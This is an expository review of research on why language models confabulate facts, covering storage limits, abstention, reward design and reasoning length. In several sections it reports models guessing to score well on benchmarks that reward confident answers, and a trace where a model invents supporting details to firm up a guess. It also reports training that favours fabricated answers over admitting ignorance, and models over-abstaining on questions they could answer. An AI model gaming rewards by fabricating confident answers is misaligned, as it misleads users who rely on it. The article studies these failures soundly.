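Published scores on other tests show the same contrast. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, rose by about two points a month. Scores on SimpleQA's factual questions rose by 0.03 points a month, though published scores were available for only ten of the models compared.

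### An independent check of Li's result

Li wrote the first version of the study in about four days, with AI agents generating the paper, code and data, and it had serious flaws. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code treated negative scores as zero, contrary to Li's paper. Li had used the line to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy, and correcting these problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

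Sturb and LawrenceC tested the flat trend over time by using separate baselines for each company and each model family, removing the reasoning variants, removing the landmark models, and scoring the answers both ways. In every version, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, well below what the Densing Law predicts. Li later dropped 89 questions, stopped penalizing wrong answers, and reported the sizes of closed models as wide ranges. Those size estimates are still too uncertain to be of much use, but the flat trend now has better support than most results in this area.

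Some newer closed models decline to answer more often, but this is unlikely to be hiding a large gain in knowledge. On tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored much lower overall. But Li's first version subtracted points for wrong answers, which should have favored models that had learned to decline, and the trend among open models was flat there too.

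Li's results also show that a fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. For places, institutions and other entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about the name and 47% of questions about the founding or opening year. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. Writers mention a famous bridge thousands of times, but few say when it opened. A user who gets good answers about a subject may therefore trust the model too much on the details.

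### Capability can grow without storage

Li argues that the trend is flat because facts, unlike skills, can't be compressed. A model that learns a general method for solving equations can apply it to equations it has never seen, so a better way of teaching that method improves many answers at once. Learning when one museum opened doesn't help the model work out when another did. Better algorithms can make skills easier to learn and may free some room, but each additional fact still takes up space.

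Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. An outside estimate, from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If Li is right, gains from better algorithms needn't bring more stored facts. A new model could be far better at proving theorems and still invent the opening year of a minor museum about as often as the old one, unless it also learned to decline such questions.

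The best closed models have nevertheless become much better at recalling facts, as their accuracy on AA-Omniscience shows. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5 came from more parameters and how much from better training on facts. Li estimates that the older model has about 0.8 trillion parameters and the newer one about 3.5 trillion, but these estimates can't settle the question because Li inferred them from how many facts the models recalled.

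If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each parameter, a developer could use the savings to build a larger model, which would have more room for facts. But a larger model costs more to run on every request, so a developer may prefer to let the model search the web for obscure facts.

### Teaching a small model more facts

Models can also be taught more facts without being made larger. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a model write its own study material. For each document, the model proposed ways to learn the contents, such as paraphrasing, linking facts together, self-testing or drawing analogies. It then used each one to produce many new texts about the same facts, and the researchers trained a model on those texts.

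Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Before further training, the model got 7% right. Training repeatedly on the original articles raised this to 16%, training on paraphrases to 26%, and training on generated questions and answers to 48%. Active Reading raised it to 66%, the same score the model got without further training when it was given the relevant article. The number of parameters was the same throughout, so a hard limit on storage can't explain the low starting score.

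But those articles make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added more articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply, and they recovered it only by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. The weaker versions made plausible mistakes. Asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one answered "geoffrey hinton", who had won it in a different year according to the same document.

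Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens of study material. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. That beat the 17.1% scored by Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger. On TriviaQA, which covers more popular trivia, WikiExpert scored 68.5%, well behind the larger model's 82.7%. Intensive training on Wikipedia gave WikiExpert many obscure facts but not the broad knowledge of a large model.

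These results limit what we can conclude from Li's flat trend, which describes how developers trained open models between 2023 and 2026, not the most a model of a given size could hold. A hospital or law firm could probably teach a small model most of what is in a defined set of documents, but someone has to choose those documents in advance. The drop from 66% on a small selection to 23.5% after training on all of Wikipedia suggests that covering everything is much harder, even allowing for the slightly different questions.

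### When a model stores a fact but can't recall it

Models store some rare facts that they seem not to know. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage separately from recall. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the fact and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the text, in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

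By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. The gap is somewhat wider because the recall test is stricter. A model passes the storage test if either of two prompts works, but it passes the recall test only if it usually gets all four questions right.

Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. But it could directly recall 85% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and only 63% of those from the least viewed.

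Size mainly helped models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had failed to store fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, a growing share of errors came from facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall.

This complicates the idea that models get rare facts wrong because they have no room to store them, but it is compatible with interference from other stored facts. A passage from the original article is a strong cue, and may help a model recall a weakly stored fact when a short question doesn't. Adding parameters may be an inefficient remedy for facts like these, since letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

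All the facts came from Wikipedia, however, which developers usually include in training and often favor. These facts are therefore much less obscure than the details of a paper that few people have read. When a model hadn't stored a fact, reasoning produced the right answer only 5% to 20% of the time, and a model may not have stored a fact that its training text mentions only once or twice.

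## Is some confabulation unavoidable, or can models learn to abstain?

A model that answers every question must sometimes be wrong, because some facts never appear in its training text and more storage can't supply them. But a model can say "I don't know" instead. The published proofs that hallucination is inevitable leave out this option, count it as a failure, or apply only to models that closely imitate their training text. Developers can train models to abstain, and in some cases this prevents many errors for each right answer lost. This training works less well when a model is confidently wrong.

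### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Nobody can list the facts missing from a training text, but we can estimate how common they are. Suppose a text mentions people's birthdays 100 times. Sixteen famous people get five mentions each, and 20 other people get one each. To estimate how often the next mention would be of someone new, we can remove one of the 100 at random and check whether the other 99 include that person's birthday. They lack it only if the person is one of the 20 mentioned once, which happens 20% of the time. The next mention should therefore have about a 20% chance of being of someone new.

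Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It needs a large sample to be accurate. OpenAI uses a guarantee from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, under which an estimate from a million mentions is within 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence. An estimate from 100 mentions could be off by 60 points.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to models that have only been pretrained to predict text. Such a model tends to produce each kind of statement about as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and Vempala call this calibration, meaning how often the model produces a statement, not whether its confidence in an answer matches its accuracy.

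If 20% of new birthday mentions concern people absent from the training text, a calibrated model will devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen. It can't work those dates out, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nearly 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even if everything in the training text was true. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

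**error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n**

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for facts that people could get wrong in countless ways, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that covers prompts and abstentions and works for birthdays too:

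**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, and δ is the miscalibration. With 100 million birthday mentions and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms total about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With a million mentions and the same singleton rate, this lower bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a calibrated model can have an error rate not much higher than the singleton rate, so for large N the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

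The 20% is a share of mentions. The share of people who appear only once is higher, at 20 of 36 in the example. The model may have memorized those 20 people, so the bound doesn't imply that it gets them wrong. Their number only indicates how much the text leaves out entirely. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The error rate will be far above 20% for someone who asks mainly about obscure people and close to zero for someone who asks about Einstein.

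Adding more text lowers the singleton rate only slowly. If birthdays followed the frequency curve that Smith and colleagues measured for scholarly concepts, ten times as much text would cut the rate by only about a third.

The bound does not explain errors about facts that appear many times or that follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala point out that most scholarly references should appear many times, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs and other people index them. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Limited storage is a more likely explanation for these errors, and it fits the finding that larger models recall references better.

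### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by relating the production of statements to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text, and the other half are false ones drawn at random from E plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a judge on this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. Then

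**error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ**

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a falsehood that the model accepts. That falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. Rejected truths count too, because a calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability that they have in real text. Very few of those statements are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

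In the birthday example, a judge could accept every birthday that appears in the training text and reject the rest. It would misjudge only the 20% of true statements that are missing from that text, which make up 10% of the test. Doubling this 10% error rate gives 20% again.

The same inequality covers errors that come from a weak model. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model can't distinguish a sentence that began "She lost it" from one that began "He lost it", so if both are equally common it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem. Greater capability can remove these errors, but it can't remove errors about a birthday missing from the model's training data unless the model looks the date up or abstains.

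### Giving up calibration

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's 2025 preprint describes a system that could never hallucinate. It answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system doesn't imitate ordinary text, so its miscalibration is large and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors.

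Training text rarely includes people saying they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a model that often gives that answer no longer matches the text. Post-training can cause this mismatch. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. That is a different measure of calibration, but Kalai and Vempala consider the result consistent with their account.

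However, giving up calibration doesn't prevent errors by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in Kalai and Vempala's framework but replace calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone won't prevent this. A model that only repeats true statements from its training data makes no errors.

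The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is close to right for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. The result supports abstaining when a model has nothing to reason from, but it doesn't prove that models can't say anything both new and true.

### Proofs from the theory of computation

Another argument for inevitability applies to every model, however its developers trained it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, list all the models of a given class and all the questions anyone could put to them, then define a "truth" that contradicts every model somewhere. A miniature version has three models and three questions:

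| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | yes |

The correct answer to each question is the opposite of the one in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. A fourth model can be made wrong in the same way on question 4. Since answers can be any string of text, Xu and colleagues can also make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

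Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat this argument and add others. Their proof that every model fails infinitely often has an error that Xu and colleagues' version avoids. It chooses which model to contradict on question k by computing k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. One of the added arguments uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, correcting it with a finite table of exceptions would give a complete solution. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the problem completely, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

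These proofs are sound under their own definitions, but they don't define confabulation as a false claim stated as fact. Xu and colleagues give each question exactly one correct output and count anything else as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the correct output is something else. The halting theorem allows only two outputs, "stops" and "doesn't stop". A model that ran each program for an hour, answered "stops" if the program had stopped, and otherwise said it didn't know would never state a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this option but object that refusing "reveals incompleteness", which is true but doesn't make the model's answers false.

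Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store unlimited facts and that learning many unrelated facts takes a great many examples. Both points are correct. They show that a model can't know everything, but they don't show that it has to guess when it doesn't know.

The "truth" in the diagonal argument is also unlike the facts that people ask about. Xu and colleagues construct it from the models' own answers so that each model gets some answer wrong, and nothing suggests that birthdays or case law follow such a rule. They argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That is true in the sense that any given model fails on some question. Programmers do ask whether a loop will end, as Mohsin and colleagues note, but their loops are usually much easier to analyze than the programs that make the general problem unsolvable.

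Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen Xu and colleagues' theorem, but deny that it explains any practical problem. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many questions without anyone noticing. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. They assume some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, but nothing about the structure of language or of the truth.

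That is a good answer to Xu and colleagues, but not to Kalai and Vempala, whose case Suzuki and colleagues explicitly set aside. Developers don't have enough good data on facts that nobody wrote down or that appear in only one obituary. If those facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, it presumably needs to see nearly every answer that people will ask for. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the computability theorems about how often models err in use. The bound from the singleton rate is much more informative, but it applies only to models that answer anyway.

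### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much an error costs. Give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise abstain.

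For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. OpenAI's preprint lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't penalize wrong answers, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench, which has a model grade replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for abstaining. They blame such tests for the fact that confabulation persists after pretraining. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question of the main tests, as some human exams do, rather than adding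 more specialized tests of hallucination. A model could then take the penalty into account when deciding whether to answer, and developers could make models more careful without losing points on the tests they advertise.

The incentive to guess is real, but it is harder to show how much of the confabulation it causes. Since Artificial Analysis began publishing a score that penalizes wrong answers, several developers have reduced how often their models guess, while others have let the rate rise.

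### How many right answers abstention costs

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of making models abstain. They had four models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then asked each model whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures in this table come from subtracting one of the paper's scores from another, so they may be off by a point.

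| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave up 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini had the worst ratio of the four, giving up 10 and avoiding 19. Even that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. However, all four would drop on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, which is Kalai and colleagues' point about incentives. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

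Stating the penalty in the instructions also helped. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, stating it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 5 to 18 out of a perfect 100, and Gemini's from 43 to 46. But the models didn't adjust enough. When the stated penalty was three times the reward, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at that penalty means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although it should have answered only when more than 75% confident.

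A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows that abstaining can prevent many wrong answers. When allowed to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told always to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining therefore lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones. The older o4-mini, which hardly ever abstained, did about as well as GPT-5-mini did when told to guess, so nearly all of GPT-5-mini's lower error rate relative to o4-mini came from declining to answer.

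### Training models to decline

Reinforcement learning is a stage of post-training in which a model tries out responses and developers reward the better ones. A reward that only distinguishes right from wrong encourages guessing over abstention, as *TIAR* (2026) notes, for the same reason that accuracy tests do. The obvious fix is to give abstention its own reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *r*, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on several models and datasets and found that changing the abstention reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

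A fixed reward can teach a model to abstain too often early in training. Many methods have the model produce a group of responses to each question, then reinforce those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, the group may contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score higher and are reinforced. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups can dominate and push models into an "abstention trap", in which they decline questions they might have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, none scores above average, so the model stops learning from that question and accuracy stalls or falls.

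*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, bases the reward for declining a question on how often the model gets that question right. The researchers estimate this rate before the abstention training and set the reward to 1 minus the rate. If the model is right 30% of the time, declining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. To discourage excessive abstention, they also penalize the model when it declines too often across a whole batch of questions. But the basic reward favors answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, and that threshold is too low for uses where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

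Larger models don't automatically learn to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that, on questions with a missing condition or a false premise, training models explicitly to abstain helped more than making them larger. OpenAI suggests that a small model may find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, but one that knows some has to judge its confidence each time. The same could happen in any field a model has partly learned, so learning more may give it new occasions to guess.

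Google's recent models show that guessing can fall sharply. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% guess rate for that model, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the newer model's gains in general capability partly to fewer hallucinations. We can't tell from the scores which changes in training were responsible.

### Errors that a model is sure about

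Abstention depends on the model being uncertain, so it doesn't prevent errors the model makes confidently. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the consistency check, as did about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude had declined a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been harder to catch.

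Some of the surviving errors were not confident. A model can guess the same popular year twice, or misjudge whether two answers agree. Other errors may come from the roughly 3% of SimpleQA's answer key that is wrong, which could account for a sizable part of Gemini's remaining 9%.

Some confident errors come from the training text, which repeats misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model trained on many repetitions of a falsehood is unlikely to treat it as doubtful. Post-training removes some of these errors, as OpenAI's preprint notes, but developers have to know that the claim is false. Asking the model again doesn't help, because it gives the same answer. Several research groups have successfully detected guesses by examining a model's internal state for signs of doubt, but this doesn't work if the model represents the falsehood just as it would a fact.

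A model that knew exactly how reliable it was would still make errors. Suppose it answers only when it is at least 90% confident, and its confidence in those answers averages 95%. Then about 5 in every 100 answers would be wrong, and the model couldn't tell which ones. Raising the threshold to 99% would remove many of these errors, but the model would also withhold several right answers for each error removed.

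### Questions without an answer key

Training methods that reward right answers need questions with known answers. *To Answer or to Abstain*, for instance, uses an answer key both to set the reward and to estimate how hard each question is. If models learn to abstain only on such questions, they could guess less on tests but still make up why a company declined or how strong the evidence for a treatment is.

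Whether the habit carries over should depend on what the model has learned. Training might teach it to act on a general internal signal of doubt, which would help with any question. There is some reason to hope so, because Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's own probabilities or internal state revealed that it was hallucinating. But training might instead teach it to say "I don't know" to particular kinds of question, such as those about the birthdays of obscure people. That would lower the guess rate on a test of short facts but have little effect on a market analysis.

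Grading makes the problem worse for open-ended work. WildBench's instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. *TIAR* similarly criticizes training on human preferences for rewarding a confident style at the expense of accuracy. So even if a model learns to abstain on questions with an answer key, it could learn to invent answers to questions without one.

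In longer answers, models also need to abstain from individual claims. A model that doesn't know one date in someone's biography should omit the date or mark it as uncertain, and still write the rest. OpenAI's preprint counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, but acknowledges that it would be natural to count degrees of error, and that hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question can all signal uncertainty. To find out whether training on short questions teaches a model to abstain from individual claims in long answers, researchers could have specialists check every claim in its long answers before and after the training, and see whether the claims it began to omit or qualify were the false ones.

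## Do longer reasoning and longer answers add errors?

A model that reasons briefly before answering usually recalls facts better than one that answers at once. Reasoning for much longer rarely increases the number of correct answers, and it leads some models to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer. Long answers contain more errors than short ones, and the error rate tends to rise toward the end.

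### More reasoning and more guesses

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Longer traces help a lot in mathematics and programming. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether longer traces also help with facts. They tested 14 models without web search on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (whose questions resemble web searches) and FRAMES (whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

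Accuracy mostly stayed flat as models reasoned longer. At its highest setting, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budget often cut their reasoning short. They showed no further gain at 2,048 tokens.

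The error rate on SimpleQA often rose between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for Grok-3 mini and for one small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Both the rises and the falls came mainly from changes in how readily the models answered. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined at the lowest setting. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined 93% rather than answering them correctly.

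Some traces also show a model becoming more confident in a guess. In one, gpt-oss-20b moves from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details. Zhao and colleagues also report that its wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through long traces, compared with 46% for short ones. This is weak evidence that the model commits earlier in long traces, because they are over eight times as long, so the wrong answer appears after more tokens than in short ones.

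The clearest benefit comes from reasoning a little instead of not at all. These are the SimpleQA results with reasoning off and at a low setting (Qwen3-8B has only one):

| Model | Right, off | Wrong, off | Right, on | Wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 25% | 41% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 82% | 22% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 77% | 3% | 30% |

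With more reasoning, GPT-5 gave many more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave no more right answers, but it declined far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more errors, because with reasoning off it had declined 58% of the questions.

### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

Without search, a model computes its whole trace from the question and its weights. If the weights contain no information about someone's birthday, neither does the trace. Zhao and colleagues state this as an inequality:

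**I(correct answer; final answer) ≤ I(correct answer; model)**

I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If m answers are equally likely beforehand and the model holds I bits about which is correct,

**share of questions not answered correctly ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m**

For birthdays, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5, so a model with no information (I = 0) must miss the right date at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since a random guess misses 99.7% of the time. It also counts abstentions as misses, so it limits how often the model can be right but doesn't imply that the model must state anything false.

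Reasoning can help a model recover facts it has stored but can't readily recall, which is consistent with the proof. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11 for the most viewed. Moderate reasoning therefore works against a shift of errors toward rare facts, at least for facts the model has stored.

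Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall facts in two ways. First, it gives them extra computation, which helps even when the text is meaningless. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model got 26% of SimpleQA Verified right, compared with 21% without reasoning. This benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. Second, related facts in the reasoning act as cues. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal straight away, but it could after listing the earlier kings.

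The facts in a reasoning trace may be false. On a set of simple template questions, Gemini answered correctly after 71% of the traces whose facts were all correct, but after only 32% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably explain much of this gap, because they produce more false facts and more wrong answers. The difference was smaller between traces for the same question, with a fitted slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Sampling noise also lowers such a slope, so the true effect may be even smaller.

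### Newer results on reasoning

Results from 2026 confirm that long reasoning adds little recall, but they don't show that it generally adds errors. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia. For gpt-oss-120B, they compared effort settings on a subset of the questions in Arabic:

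| Effort | Reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |

Errors fell here, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw them rise by 25 points in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The results probably differ because the larger model declined almost no questions at low effort, so few abstentions could become wrong answers at higher effort. The comparison also leaves out questions on which the model too often ran out of tokens before answering, which probably makes the high setting look better than it is. At its default setting, the model used about twice as many tokens on facts it didn't know as on facts it did.

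*HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a reference world, found that reasoning had almost no effect on error rates. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% with reasoning off and between 4.8% and 5.0% at every other setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% to about 8%, mostly because it made more errors on questions about causes. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models confabulated more than other models, but gpt-oss-20b confabulated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. So the length of the reasoning trace can't fully explain why reasoning models confabulated more.

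Training might contribute to these errors, because reinforcement learning often rewards a trace for reaching the right answer, whatever else it contains. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that up to 55% of the sentences in traces with correct answers were hallucinated, and that models learned some of these falsehoods. On 39 questions where a model could choose between the true answer and its own hallucinated one, it chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass.

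But *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) showed that reinforcement learning can also teach models to recall facts better. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a matched comparison in which a change both improved a model's reasoning and made it less factual, and found none. The rise in errors from o1 to o3 is therefore poor evidence that better reasoning causes confabulation.

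### How one false claim leads to another

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues. If it writes that an actor was born in 1934, it will tend to give ages and school years that fit 1934. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off. On most of the tests, a Claude model with web search split the models' answers into claims and checked each one.

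Chakrabarti compares each model with an "oracle", a larger model that stands in for a better-informed writer. For every token the model might write next, δ is the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the oracle's. Bias is the average of δ, and risk is its variance, which measures how widely δ varies from token to token:

**average of δ² = bias² + risk**

Suppose the model gives 1921 and 1934 a 50% chance each, and the oracle gives them 80% and 20%. Then δ is −0.47 for 1921 and 0.92 for 1934. The average is 0.22, so bias² is only 0.05, but the variance is 0.48. Although the average difference is small, half the time the model will write 1934, which has only a 20% chance under the oracle, and the rest of the answer will have to follow from the wrong year.

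The model can't compute this risk because it doesn't have the oracle's probabilities. Its own uncertainty jumps at the first false claim and falls back within about one token, since the words after a date are easy to predict. The model's disagreement with the oracle takes three to five tokens to fall by half.

To measure how errors follow one another, Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both true and false claims, which excludes subjects the model got entirely right or entirely wrong. The last column is the difference between the two rates.

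| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

New errors and follow-on errors both become less frequent as the models grow. The relative risk rises because new errors fall faster proportionally. In percentage points, the added risk of an error after a false claim hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upward.

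Two false claims in a row may also share a cause, such as a little-known period of someone's life. To test for causation, Chakrabarti narrowed the spread of δ at points of strong disagreement while holding its average fixed. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Widening the spread didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbing the text doesn't by itself explain the gain. But the method depends on the oracle's knowledge to determine which tokens to suppress. Four of the six models also contributed only 20 to 23 answers each, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model afterward.

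A second experiment narrowed the spread only between two consecutive false claims, after which 21% to 60% of the second claims were either true or not verified as false. This result is less convincing because Chakrabarti selected pairs whose second claim was false, so resampling alone would have corrected some of them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 61% to 67% of the second claims were still false, no better than the 50% in the table.

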